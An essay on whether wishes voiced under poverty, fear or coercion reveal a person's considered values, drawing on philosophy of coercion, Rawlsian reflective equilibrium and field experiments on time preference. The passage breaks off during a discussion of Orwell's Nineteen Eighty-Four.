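# Whether Preferences Expressed Under Scarcity or Threat Count as Considered Values

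## The question and its terms

People who are short of money, frightened, in pain or seriously ill often say they want things they did not want before, and some stop wanting them once the trouble passes. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and doctors have had to decide how to interpret such wishes. One view is that hardship makes lesser concerns fall away and reveals what a person cares about most. A rival view is that the wish reflects the pressure more than the person, and that acting on it should wait until she can think clearly. The dispute centers on the difference between a preference expressed at a given moment and a considered value, which a person would endorse after informed reflection in conditions fit for reflecting.

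A hypothetical case will help distinguish the terms. A tenant who has voted in every election since she turned eighteen is three weeks from eviction. When an interviewer for a housing survey asks what she would give for a guaranteed home, she says she would give up her right to vote. Nobody can offer her that trade. A listener could conclude that voting never mattered much to her, that it matters a great deal but homelessness is worse, or that she is too frightened for her answer to mean anything.

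### Preference, choice and value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, so the tenant can prefer the home without thinking that everybody ought to. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas "good" and "desired" can describe one thing alone. So although the tenant ranks a home above her vote, she may still prize the vote above almost everything else she has.

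People use "preference" more loosely in everyday English. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four everyday senses of the word. People may mean that they enjoy one thing more than another, that they judge it better, that they would choose it, or that they favour someone (as when a housing office gives families priority). A judgment that one thing is better can be partial, based on one consideration, or total, based on every consideration the person thinks relevant. The tenant's answer bears on what she values only if it is a total ranking, in which safety and citizenship both count. A frightened person may well give a partial ranking, based on safety alone, and sound as if she were giving a total one.

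Hausman thinks that economists mean total comparative evaluations when they speak of preferences, and that they should. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes both claims and argues that economics does not need the kind of explicit definition he wants. Their dispute is about economics, and the difference between a partial and a total ranking holds whichever side is right.

A preference is a state of mind, distinct from the act of choosing. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference purely through choice, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preference, most economists have not gone that far. One difficulty is that choices also depend on beliefs. If the tenant wrongly thinks that a cheap flat has gone, she will sign up for a hostel she likes less, and anyone who infers her preference from her choice will wrongly conclude that she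 prefers the hostel. People also have preferences between things they cannot choose between. The tenant cannot trade her vote for a home, so no choice of hers could reveal which she values more, and someone would have to ask her.

Her reply is an expressed preference, meaning something a person says or chooses on a particular occasion. We can treat it as behaviour like any other and ask why she said it, perhaps to shock the interviewer or in the hope of getting help. We can also treat it as a report from the one person with direct access to her mind, which may or may not be accurate.

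A more awkward possibility is that she had no ranking to report. Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued in 1993 that people construct their overall preferences when someone elicits them, and that the framing of the question affects the result. The tenant may never have weighed a home against a vote before the interview. Some gaps like this can be filled in only one way, which more knowledge or reflection would reveal. Others can be filled in several ways, and nothing settles in advance which one the person will arrive at. Still others seem impossible to fill because the two things have no common basis for comparison, as when someone has to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. If reflection would fill the tenant's gap in only one way, fear may be hiding an answer that is already hers. If it could fill the gap in several ways, the eviction has helped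 to form her ranking. She might have formed a different one in a calmer month, and it isn't clear that either would be more truly hers.

Valuing something requires more than preferring it. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, treats valuing as an attitude distinct from desire. On this account, a person who values something must want, love or esteem it for its own sake, and continue to do so over time. She must identify with that attitude as part of who she is and wants to be, and it must shape her emotions and deliberations. She must also see it as justifying what she does, and be adequately informed about the thing she values. An urge to knock down icicles fails nearly all of these conditions. The tenant's attachment to voting, after so many elections, probably meets them. Her wish to trade her vote away probably does not, because the trade is only a means to getting a home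 and the wish may not outlast the threat of eviction.

Philosophers disagree about what valuing something involves. Some accounts discussed in *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* equate it with judging the thing valuable, and others add motivation and a range of fitting emotions. These accounts mostly agree about what a person values in ordinary times, but they can differ when she is under pressure. If the tenant now judged voting to be pointless, yet still felt ashamed at the thought of losing it, a theory based on judgement and a theory based on emotion would disagree about whether she still valued it.

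The word "considered" adds a requirement of reflection. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, whose book is reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, holds that an appropriate value must be "reflectively endorsed" and "suited to our desires and emotions", so approval on reflection is not enough alone. The best-known statement of the conditions suitable for reflection is John Rawls's rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, that moral reasoning should start from judgments people make when they are not scared or upset. Full-information accounts are much more demanding, because they define a person's good by what she would want if she knew everything relevant.

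### How a bad situation changes what she says

The simplest explanation of the tenant's answer is that her options have got worse and the stakes have risen. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she values having both a home and a vote at 100, a home without a vote at 70, and a vote without a home at 0. Keeping her vote is then worth 100 multiplied by her chance of staying housed without the bargain, so she would accept the bargain only if that chance fell below 70 per cent. Last year she would have put it at 95 per cent and refused. The eviction notice cuts it to 40 per cent, and now she would accept. None of the three values has changed, and she still counts losing her vote as a serious loss, worth 30 points. If she acted on such a ranking, she would be making a constrained choice, one explained by her poor options and unchanged values.

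Her situation can also change what she knows or attends to. Suppose the 40 per cent is a mistake, and a housing adviser explains that the court will probably give her time, so that her real chance is 80 per cent. She goes back to keeping her vote. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a model of such shifts in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preference sets out. The utility U of a proposition is the average value of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by how probable the person thinks each of them. When she comes to accept a new proposition A, her utility for any X becomes

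U_A(X) = U(A ∩ X)

that is, she now values X as she previously valued X and A together. Let A be "my landlord is evicting me" and X be "I keep my vote". The tenant's new valuation of keeping her vote, 40, is the one she had all along for keeping it while facing eviction. A testable consequence follows. If only her beliefs have changed, then last year, in comfort, she should have given the same answer to the question "what if you were about to lose your home?" If she would have answered differently, and had understood what she was being asked, something besides her beliefs has moved.

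The model treats true and false beliefs alike, so it cannot distinguish a tenant with bad options from one with bad information. Telling them apart requires checking whether the 40 per cent figure is right. The model also doesn't account for attention. The tenant may know that tenants without votes have little influence over the politicians who write housing law, but not have this in mind when she answers. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes a version of the informed-desire view on which a person must have "vividly appreciated" the facts as well as known them, and the tenant could know them without vividly appreciating them.

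The remaining possibility is that she has come to care about different things. In the arithmetic, the 70 itself rises to 98 because voting has nearly ceased to matter to her. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker doubted that anyone needs this kind of explanation, arguing that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising can all come from stable preferences meeting new prices, incomes and information. Of the several replies, the one from self-restraint seems the hardest to answer. A person who arranges her life now to curb an appetite she expects to have later is treating her own motives as things that change. Even where the change is real, one answer reveals little of it. If someone goes off her usual brand of mustard and moves a lower-ranked brand above it, that doesn't determine where a brand that used to sit between them now belongs. Likewise, the interviewer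 knows that the tenant has placed a home above her vote, but not where she would put her freedom to move to another city.

These explanations lead to different expectations. If she answered as she did because her options were poor, the offer of her sister's spare room should quickly bring back her old answer. If she held a false belief, talking to the adviser should be enough. If she has stopped caring about politics, neither will help much. In practice these causes mix, since a single notice can both worsen her options and take up all her attention, and years of such notices might gradually end her interest in public life.

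*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) discusses adaptive preferences, which are preferences shaped by a person's limited options, and proposes replacing the word "preferences" with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values". It argues that the distinction matters in practice because values are central to a person's sense of who she is, so trying to change them is likely to cause inner conflict, distress and a weaker capacity to act. A visitor who misdiagnoses the tenant's problem and lectures her on the worth of democracy, when she lacks a flat, has tried the most intrusive remedy on someone who did not need it.

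### Felt and actual, passing and lifelong

A threat and the sense of a threat can occur separately. A tenant who hasn't opened the letter withdrawing her eviction notice is as frightened as before, though she is no longer in danger. Her neighbour, whose landlord has gone to court without her knowledge, is in danger but calm. Perceived scarcity is similarly distinct from poverty, since it means having less than one feels one needs, whether or not one is poor by an outside measure. A person's options depend on her actual situation, while her fear and attention depend on how she perceives it. Her material circumstances alone therefore don't show whether her judgement is under strain.

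How long the scarcity or threat lasts also matters. The tenant is in what psychologists call a hot state, driven by a strong bodily or emotional urge such as fear, pain or hunger. Without it, she would be in a cold state. Her trouble had a beginning and, with luck, will end, so an observer can compare this week's answer with her twenty years of turning out to vote, and can ask her again in the spring. Somebody who has been insecure since birth has no earlier, calmer ranking to compare with, and her wishes may be stable and hers by any ordinary test.

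### Evidence and weight

Two questions about the tenant's statement are easy to confuse. The evidential question is whether what she says is good evidence of what she would endorse on reflection. The question of weight is whether other people should give her statement any weight in deciding what to do, even if it is not good evidence of what she would endorse.

The history of welfare economics shows why the answers can differ. As Heathwood recounts, A. C. Pigou held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of mind, and used people's desires, measured in money, as an indirect indication of them. Later economists came to hold that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. Pigou would treat the tenant's answer as indirect evidence of her welfare, and could ask whether fear had made it unreliable. A strict follower of the later view would say that getting what she wants is good for her because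 she wants it, unless the theory counts only the wants she would have if better informed.

Heathwood's own example is a man craving cherry pie who does not know that he has become allergic to cherries. The informed-desire theorist concludes that the pie is not good for him, since he would not want it if he knew. Heathwood points out that a simpler theory can handle the case. On that theory, eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because the illness will frustrate so many of his other desires. By the same reasoning, getting a home on the terms she names could be a real good to the tenant this month even if she would reject those terms when calm. The harm would come later, at each election she had to sit out.

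Some reasons for giving weight to the tenant's words do not depend on her good. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* warns that classing forced trade-offs as adaptive preferences risks testimonial injustice, the wrong of giving a speaker less credit than she deserves, against people who simply have few options. Some reasons against acting on her preference are also independent of her good. Even if she would endorse the bargain after a calm year of thought, a state could still refuse to buy votes, from her or from anyone, for the sake of its other citizens. She may also have been thinking of her children, in which case a sincere and considered preference would be a poor guide to her own welfare. And the parts of her answer need not carry equal weight. A housing minister could treat it as a strong reason to find her a home but no reason to take away her vote.

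A patient in pain or terror may accept or refuse an irreversible treatment, and her doctor has to decide whether to follow her choice. A development agency that gives poor people only what they ask for may prolong the deprivation that led them to ask for little. If it overrules them, it may mistake a sensible compromise for impaired judgment. A government that surveys its citizens during a war or an epidemic may make a trade of liberty for safety permanent in law when they meant it to be temporary.

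## Choosing from bad options without a change of values

The idea that pressure can change a person's options without changing her values goes back to antiquity, and economists have more recently tested a version of it on people who are short of money.

### Cargo thrown overboard

In *Book 3* of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that any sensible person on a ship caught in a storm will throw goods overboard to save himself and the crew. He calls such acts mixed but closer to voluntary, because the person moves his own limbs, could have refused, and has good reason at that moment to act as he does. The act is involuntary only in the sense that nobody would choose to lose cargo for its own sake. A man carried off by the wind differs because he contributes nothing to what happens.

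A merchant on that ship can keep the same ranking in calm and storm, just as the tenant's three values stayed fixed while her chances fell. His other actions show that he still values the cargo. He throws the cheapest crates overboard first, and if a chest of silk washes ashore, he collects it.

Aristotle is interested in praise and blame, and he limits what bad options can excuse. He thinks we forgive people who do wrong under pressure that nobody could endure, but that there are some acts a person should die rather than commit. He finds it ridiculous that Alcmaeon, in a play by Euripides, claims he was forced to kill his mother because his father had threatened him with a curse. Alcmaeon's options were bad, but his choice still shows that he ranked his mother's life below his own escape from the curse. A constrained choice does express a ranking, but it should not be treated as a ranking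 of options the person never had, such as keeping or losing the silk on a calm day.

Thomas Hobbes used the same example in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, and drew a stronger conclusion. He says the man who throws his goods overboard for fear of sinking does it "very willingly", and so acts freely. So does the man who pays a debt only for fear of prison. Hobbes reaches this conclusion because he defines liberty as the absence of external obstacles, and fear is not one. He accepted the awkward consequence that "covenants extorted by fear are valid" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*).

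Even if Hobbes is right that a debtor who pays for fear of prison acts freely, we learn very little from the payment about what he values, since an honest man and a cheat would both pay under that threat.

### What giving in to a threat tells an observer

Unlike a storm, a person who makes a threat wants a particular result. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion has shaped most later discussion of the difference this makes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, P coerces Q when P wants to keep Q from doing something and tells her that, if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it worse for her than not doing it. Q must also find the claim credible and refrain partly to avoid the consequence. Q's values need not change, because the threat relies on her already caring about what P proposes to damage.

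Philosophers also need to distinguish threats from offers, and they usually do so by asking whether the proposal would leave the person worse off than in some baseline situation. Nozick's baseline was the normal and expected course of events, and in some cases what morality requires. Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable standard. His example, which the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) describes, is a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the consequences of an action with those it would have had without the proposer's involvement. By this test the merchant is still making an offer, because without him the customers could not buy from him at any price, while the robber is making a threat, because the traveller would otherwise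 keep both her wallet and her life.

Frankfurt also held that a threat coerces a person only if she cannot help giving in to it, so coercion is rarer on his account than on Nozick's. When she cannot help giving in, her act is especially poor evidence of a considered value, because she would have done the same whatever she thought of her own motive.

The choice of baseline matters a good deal in cases of poverty. Nozick argued that a worker whose only alternatives are a badly paid job and starvation is not coerced, because the employers are acting within their rights. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, points out that this answer makes coercion an essentially moral concept. Their disagreement bears more on whether the employer has wronged her, and perhaps on whether anyone should hold her to the contract, than on what she values. Her acceptance shows that she prefers the job to starving,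 and it would show the same if a drought had narrowed her options and no employer had done anything wrong.

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* classes most of the work since Nozick as "coercee-focused", because that work explains coercion by how the victim's situation changes. The coercer's aims also matter to anyone trying to infer values from behaviour. A competent coercer chooses a penalty large enough to outweigh whatever the victim cares about, so nearly everyone gives in, regardless of their values.

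Suppose that half the tenants in a city care deeply about voting. Facing eviction, 95 per cent of those who care would trade the vote for a home, and so would 99 per cent of those who don't. If a tenant agrees to the trade, the probability that she cares deeply about voting falls from 50 per cent to 49. If she refuses, it rises to 83 per cent. Giving in under heavy pressure is therefore hardly evidence that someone lacks a value, though refusing can be strong evidence that she holds it. These results depend on how similarly the two groups respond. An observer would learn far more from a tenant's response to a mild threat that only the indifferent would give in to.

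A choice made under threat, unlike one made in a storm, can also reflect an objection to being threatened. A shopkeeper might pay $100 to mend a broken window but refuse to pay $100 to a man who threatens to break it, because she objects to the threat. If we used her refusal to estimate how much she values the window, we would get the wrong figure.

### Money now or money later

Economists have studied a version of this problem in detail in their work on impatience. They often offer people a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and use the answers to estimate how much weight each person gives to the future. The answers also depend on how much money the person has, even though the weight they are used to estimate seems like a fairly deep fact about someone.

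Suppose the tenant has $50 to spend this week and $200 next week, and cannot borrow. She is not at all impatient, in the sense that she cares about next week exactly as much as this one. The benefit she gets from spending an amount c in a week is its natural logarithm, ln(c), so each extra dollar helps her less than the one before. Someone offers her $10 now or $20 next week. The two options would add

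$10 now: ln(60/50) = 0.182

$20 next week: ln(220/200) = 0.095

and she takes the $10. Now suppose that she has $125 to spend in each week. The same offers would add

$10 now: ln(135/125) = 0.077

$20 next week: ln(145/125) = 0.148

and she waits for the $20.

Her attitude to the future is the same in both cases, and so is her total spending of $250. An interest-free loan of $75 would take her from the first case to the second. Without the loan, she would need $40 next week in place of $10 now, because 240/200 equals 60/50. An observer who knew nothing about her finances would conclude that she values next week at a quarter of this week, when she values them equally. She also passes the test the Jeffrey model suggests for whether only her circumstances have changed. If we had asked her in the comfortable month what she would do with only $50 until next week, she would have said she would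 take the $10.

People with different values can also look equally patient in an experiment. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, give the example of two people who each earn 3 in each of two periods and can borrow or save at zero interest. One cares equally about both periods and spends 3 and 3. The other gives the second period half the weight of the first and spends 4 and 2. If an experimenter offers them small sums at different dates, they make the same choices, because each has already adjusted her spending until a little more money is worth the same to her in either period.

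Their full model covers people between these extremes, who can borrow and save to some extent. What an experiment measures, they argue, is the rate at which a person would currently exchange money next period for money now. They call it the marginal rate of intertemporal substitution, or MRS:

MRS_t = u′(c_t, ρ_t) / E_t[d_{t+1} u′(c_{t+1}, ρ_{t+1})] = R′(s_t)

Here u′ is the benefit of a little more spending, c is spending, and ρ stands for events such as illness or theft that make the need for money more urgent. E_t is the expectation formed at time t, and d is the weight given to the future. On the right, s is savings and R′(s) is the return on the last unit saved, or the cost of the last unit borrowed. Dean and Sautmann assume that R′ falls as savings rise, so borrowing becomes more expensive as a household's debt grows. A bad week therefore raises the measured rate without any change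 in d. They call a rise in ρ a "preference shock", which is misleading here because a father who suddenly needs money for his child's medicine has not begun to care about different things.

Researchers who infer patience directly from these experiments must assume "narrow bracketing", meaning that people ignore the rest of their finances when deciding about the experimental money. The model makes that assumption testable, because it predicts different changes in measured impatience under different assumptions about the household.

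| Assumption about the household | When savings rise | When income rises | After an illness, theft or breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its other finances | No change | No change | No change |
| Borrows and saves freely at a fixed rate | No change | No change | No change |
| Cannot borrow or save at all | No change | Falls | Rises |
| Borrows on terms that worsen with debt | Falls | Falls | Rises |

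Dean and Sautmann tested these predictions on 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali, in the autumn of 2012. For three consecutive weeks, interviewers recorded each household's income and spending and offered its head a series of choices between 300 CFA francs (about 60 US cents) in a week and amounts from 50 to 400 francs immediately. At each visit, they paid out one randomly picked choice.

The results match the bottom row of the table. An extra $100 of income in a week was associated with a fall of about 0.18 in the measured rate. The fall was about 0.41 for income the household had least control over, such as rent and loan repayments received from other people. About a third of the weekly reports included an unexpected loss or illness, which raised the rate by about 0.28. Household heads also became less impatient as savings increased.

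Dean and Sautmann argue that if week-to-week changes in people's tastes drove both their finances and their answers, the link between the two should be strongest for income that people can adjust, such as wages. In their data, the link was close to zero for labour income and strong for outside payments. This is a good argument against that explanation, but they describe the analysis by source of income as exploratory. They also had to infer changes in savings from income minus spending because they had no direct measure.

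The average measured rate was 4.7, meaning that the typical respondent valued one franc now as much as 4.7 francs in a week. An emergency raised that rate by only about 6 per cent. Changes in circumstances help to explain why a household looked more impatient in one week than in another, but they leave most of the average unexplained. Some of the rest may come from the fixed cost of arranging even a small loan, or from doubt that the interviewer would come back with the money. In addition, 238 people took the earlier payment every time, perhaps because they had reached their borrowing limit or had not engaged with the questions. Real impatience may also account for part of the average, but the choices alone cannot show how much.

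### Before and after payday

If a lack of cash makes people look impatient, they should look impatient in choices about money but not in choices about things that cash cannot buy. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, used this idea in an experiment with Americans whose household income was $40,000 a year or less. They randomly assigned 3,821 people to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. Only the first of their two studies included choices that tested patience. In that study, the typical person in the before-payday group had 31 per cent less in the bank than the typical person in the after-payday group.

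In the choices about money, participants divided $500 between an earlier payment, which would arrive either today or in four weeks, and a later payment that earned interest. A person is present-biased if she wants the earlier payment more strongly when it is immediate. Among the 1,060 people who completed these choices, moving the earlier payment from four weeks away to today led the before-payday group to shift $10.60 more towards it than the after-payday group did. The difference is statistically clear but modest, at about 2 per cent of the budget. The two groups responded equally to changes in the interest rate, so the people waiting for their pay were still thinking about the future.

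In the effort task, participants chose between a shorter survey soon and a 30-minute survey a month later. Putting off tedious work is a common failure of self-control, and being short of money gives people no obvious reason to do it. If scarcity weakened self-control, the before-payday group should have postponed the work more readily. Among 1,025 people, Carvalho and his co-authors found no such difference. Both groups were present-biased about effort, with a monthly discount rate 9 percentage points higher when the shorter survey was due within 5 days than when it was due within 90. The before-payday group's estimated bias was slightly smaller than the other group's, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that the true bias was more than about 2 points larger.

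Carvalho and colleagues conclude that the people nearing payday were probably responding to a shortage of cash, with their self-control unchanged. The best evidence for this is the contrast between money and effort, but people may discount the two differently for unrelated reasons. About 30 per cent of the before-payday group also did not start the survey until after payday, which would have made any difference between the groups harder to detect. Comparing people with and without a credit card provides weaker evidence. The before-payday effect was significant among people without a card and about half as large among people with one, but the difference between those two estimates was not significant. The shortage was also brief, and everyone knew when it would end, so we can infer little about permanent poverty from the results. Whether scarcity impairs thinking is a separate and disputed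 question.

Present bias could also explain both the payday and the Mali results. A person who really is present-biased may spend her wages early and run out before the next payday, or fail to save for an emergency. Random assignment makes the two payday groups alike, but it doesn't explain why so many people had run low by the end of the pay cycle. Cassidy (2018) raised this objection in *Are the poor so present-biased?* and ran an experiment in which chance alone decided when people would be short of money.

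Her participants were 525 women in rural Pakistan, all clients of a microfinance organisation. Each was due a fee of 1,000 rupees, about a day's income for the average household in the sample. Half received it at the first session, before making choices about money, and half learned that they would receive it two weeks later. Being told to wait made women 31 per cent more likely to appear present-biased. A computer had chosen who would wait, so differences in character cannot explain the result. Cassidy also found no sign that changes in trust, optimism or cognitive functioning explained it.

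A second part of her study gives a reason not to assume that people who are short of money always want it sooner. She interviewed some villages before the wheat harvest, when money was tight, and others after it had begun. Women in the first group were 32 per cent less likely to make consistent choices over time, but mostly because they were unusually willing to wait in the near term. Cassidy suggests that they may have been saving as a precaution while the size of the harvest was uncertain, or that they may have wanted the money to arrive when they could more easily hide it from their husbands and relatives. Nobody could have worked out either motive from the amounts on offer, and identifying a person's real options requires detailed knowledge of her situation.

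All these experiments involve modest sums and delays of weeks or months, so they can't settle how people would trade away liberties or relationships. But they do undermine an inference many people would make about the tenant. If we can't tell how much someone cares about next week from her choice between $10 and $20 without knowing how much cash she has, we should be wary of concluding from the tenant's answer about the vote, given three weeks before eviction, that she doesn't care about voting.

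### When she disowns the trade-off itself

Bad options fully explain a choice only if the person would stand by it as a response to those options. Back on land, Aristotle's merchant regrets the storm and the loss of his silk, but he says he would throw the silk overboard again in another storm, knowing only what he knew then.

A different merchant might lighten the ship by throwing a stowaway overboard, keep his silk, and be horrified once ashore. He agrees that the ship had to be lightened but says he should have thrown the silk. The storm can't explain his choice as it explains the first merchant's, because a man who had ranked human life above silk throughout would have thrown the silk. Either he did not hold that ranking when he acted, or something stopped him from acting on it.

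The tenant could turn out to resemble either merchant. Suppose she is safely housed by the spring, and someone reminds her of the interview. If she says she would still make the bargain facing that notice, the explanation from bad options fits her well. It no longer fits if she says she should have kept her vote and taken her chances even then. Fear may have changed how much each thing mattered to her at the time, or her values may have changed since. She may also have forgotten how frightening the winter was, and her winter answer may have been better informed. Nobody can run this check on someone who has had few options all her life.

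## Why judgments made in fear are set aside, and whether they should be

The tenant was frightened when she said she would trade her vote for a home, and a listener might set her answer aside for that reason alone. The listener could cite John Rawls's rule for setting aside judgments made in fear, though he meant it for judgments about justice, not personal wishes.

### Rawls's rule

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) tries to describe our sense of justice by working back from people's judgments to principles, much as a linguist works back from the sentences native speakers accept to the rules behind them. He says that we can discard judgments "made with hesitation, or in which we have little confidence", and can also leave out those we make in fear or distress, or with something to gain from the answer. The rest are considered judgments, which people make in circumstances where the usual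 excuses for a mistake don't apply.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts Rawls's conditions for considered judgments under ability, opportunity and desire. The person judging should be reasonably well informed, be in a fit state to think, and have no stake in the result. Fear comes under opportunity, because a frightened person may know all the facts and badly want to be right but still be in no state to weigh the facts.

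Rawls thinks that similar criteria pick out considered judgments "of any kind", so it seems we can apply them to the tenant, though they need some changes first. The rule exists to remove moral judgments that are likely to be mistaken. But if the tenant says she would rather have a home than a vote, it isn't obvious what she could be mistaken about. We have to supply a standard, such as what she would endorse on informed reflection, and treat her answer as evidence of that.

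We also have to revise the condition about having something to gain. A juror who stands to make money from the verdict is a bad juror, but a wish about one's own life ought to take account of what one stands to gain. A narrower worry remains that the tenant might change her answer to please an interviewer who could help her. Fear can also be part of what a preference is about, since a patient terrified of surgery has a reason to avoid it that a calmer patient lacks.

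A person whose wish a housing office ignores also has to live with the result, and may lose a home, whereas no one loses a home because a philosopher left a judgment out of a theory.

With those changes, the argument for ignoring the tenant's answer runs as follows:

1. We should infer what a person values only from judgments she makes without distortion.
2. Fear distorts judgment.
3. So we should not infer what a person values from judgments she makes in fear.

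### Discarding evidence or correcting for its faults

The first premise implies that we should throw out a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy, even though it is still useful to anyone who knows about the fault.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, object to Rawls's rule on similar grounds. In reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method, a person moves back and forth between her judgments and general principles, revising either until they fit together and she has considered the serious alternatives. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would have her include every judgment she actually holds. The fact that she made a judgment in a panic may still count against it, but she would weigh that fact during the process, along with everything else.

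Rechnitzer and Schmidt grant that fear and self-interest often explain why people get things wrong, and that someone with fewer judgments to examine will finish sooner. Their main worry is that later reflection can't vindicate or correct a judgment that was dropped at the start. "I am being treated unfairly here," for example, is usually the judgment of someone who is upset and has something to gain, so the filter would remove it. Requiring confidence creates the same problem. They borrow an example from the philosopher de Maagt, of someone who hesitantly judged that homosexuality was no sin when most people thought it was.

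An obvious objection is that without a strict filter, we will accept bad judgments and keep them. In 2010 Kelly and McGrath imagined someone who believes that morality requires us to kill at random now and then. She might be calm, confident and impartial, and adjust all her other beliefs to fit. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that she would have to answer the arguments against her belief and find some independent support for it. They find it very hard to imagine her succeeding, though they can't prove it impossible. Whoever is right about the method, her calm doesn't make the belief more credible.

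The case for admitting all judgments, including those made in fear, depends on having time to sort through them afterwards. Rechnitzer and Schmidt leave open whether a filter might be justified as a shortcut when time is very short. They think this is rare in moral philosophy, but it is common in hospitals and housing offices. Even there, a filter helps only if other evidence of the person's preferences remains, such as a statement a patient made last year when she was well. If she had never thought about the matter until today, a doctor who discards what she says can only guess what she would want.

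Edward (2022), in *Moral philosophy and problems of anxiety*, makes a related point about people who cannot get calm. The sensible advice to an anxious person is to wait until he feels better or ask somebody he trusts, but if he stays anxious and trusts nobody, he has to think while anxious or not think about the question. Edward also objects that setting aside anxious judgments gives people an easy way to dodge criticism. Suppose a man can stay calm after making one judgment that conflicts with his moral system, but not after making two. He may ignore the second because he made it while anxious, so he never has to count more than one counterexample against his system. A councillor who believes that any sensible person can keep a home could protect that belief by finding each further hard case too upsetting to think about.

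Someone may also make the same judgment in every state except a calm one. Edward, in *Moral philosophy and psychoanalysis*, compares such states to unreliable witnesses who don't know each other and report the same event. Suppose a woman says she wants to leave her husband when she is drunk, when she is frightened and when she is joking, but never when she is sober and calm. We start out 20 per cent confident that she would endorse leaving on reflection, and we think she is twice as likely to make each remark if she would. Three independent remarks raise our confidence to 67 per cent. But Edward notes that the states may be connected. If one passing grievance caused all three remarks, they count as only one, and our confidence rises only to 33 per cent. Her silence when calm is also evidence against the idea, unless that is when she finds it hardest to admit that she wants to leave.

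The first premise is therefore too strong. A distorted judgment should count for less than a clear one, and how much less depends on how distorted it is and what other evidence we have.

### Fear that gets things right

Experiments can measure how far fear shifts people's choices, but a shift is not necessarily a distortion. A hiker who hears the ice crack and is suddenly afraid has noticed a real danger, and she would be wrong to carry on as before.

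Some philosophers, including Christine Tappolet, hold that emotions can give us reasons for judgments about value. Rechnitzer and Schmidt use this work to argue against the requirement of calm. These reasons are defeasible, meaning further information can cancel them. If fear is a way of perceiving danger, we can check it as we check eyesight, by asking whether the danger is there and whether the person was well placed to see it. A tenant's fear of eviction passes this check if her eviction notice is valid, but not if the notice has been withdrawn in a letter she hasn't opened yet.

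Fear may also respond to something a person cannot yet describe. Rechnitzer and Schmidt connect this to what Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the concepts they need to explain what is happening to them. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, an employee who dreaded being alone with her manager might have had no other reason to give for wanting to leave her job, and in a calmer mood she might have talked herself out of leaving.

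Even accurate fear supports a preference less than it seems to. The tenant may be right that losing her home would be terrible, but her preference compares that loss with losing the vote. She can learn from her fear how bad homelessness would be, but not how bad it would be to lose the vote. If the fear also keeps the vote out of her mind, her ranking will be partial, based on safety alone, even though everything she says about safety is correct. The second premise is most plausible when applied to comparisons between what a person fears and something she has stopped thinking about.

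### What the safe forget

Comfort can make people neglect things too. Someone who has eaten well for years finds it easy to say she would never sell her vote for food. If we replace "fear" with "comfort" in the argument above, we can conclude that what comfortable people say about hardship doesn't count either. This is the symmetry objection. Rechnitzer and Schmidt lend it some support when they say that emotions can point us to things we overlook or repress when calm.

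A lecture page titled *Against Reflective Equilibrium?* draws on Joshua Greene's work to argue that our intuitive judgments depend on fast mental processes, which sacrifice some accuracy for speed and do well enough in familiar situations. We should expect errors in unfamiliar ones, so even when we are calm, we may lack the favourable conditions that Rawls requires. For example, someone who has never gone without food may misjudge questions about hunger. The argument depends on a disputed psychological theory, and Peter Railton has defended intuition in new circumstances against it. It also does little to support judgments made in fear, because a first eviction is unfamiliar to the person going through it.

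The best reply is that Rawls required the ability and opportunity to judge well, not comfort. A comfortable person who has no idea what need is like falls short on ability because she is poorly informed, while a frightened person falls short on opportunity. The comfortable person can correct this while staying calm, by listening to people who face eviction or recalling a bad year of her own, and then see whether she still holds her opinion. The frightened person usually has to stop being frightened before she can weigh things properly, and she can't do that at will.

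This reply gives us a reason to prefer calm judgments that are also well informed. It does not entitle a comfortable official to overrule the tenant merely because he is calm and she is not, since he must first listen to her to be well informed.

The reply is weaker if nobody can learn how bad hunger is from a description, and if people who have been hungry soon forget. In that case the best judge might be someone who was recently hungry and is now safe, though even she may have trouble judging. In January the tenant thinks she was naive to care so much about politics, and in June she thinks she was panicking in January. Her calm in June settles which view is right only if she hasn't forgotten something important by then.

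### Winston and the rats

A bolder view is that we should trust what people want in extreme situations more than anything they say in comfort. On this view, people in comfort can claim values without giving anything up for them, and we learn which ones they really hold when they are in danger.

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), Winston Smith and Julia are lovers living under a totalitarian government. They expect the police to make them confess, but believe nobody can make them stop loving each other. After his arrest, Winston confesses to everything under torture but still loves Julia. Then his interrogator, O'Brien, threatens to strap a cage of starving rats to his face. Winston fears rats more than anything, and he screams at O'Brien to do it to Julia instead. When the two meet again, Julia says she betrayed him too. She rejects the excuse that people say such things only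 to make the torture stop, and says they mean them at the time.

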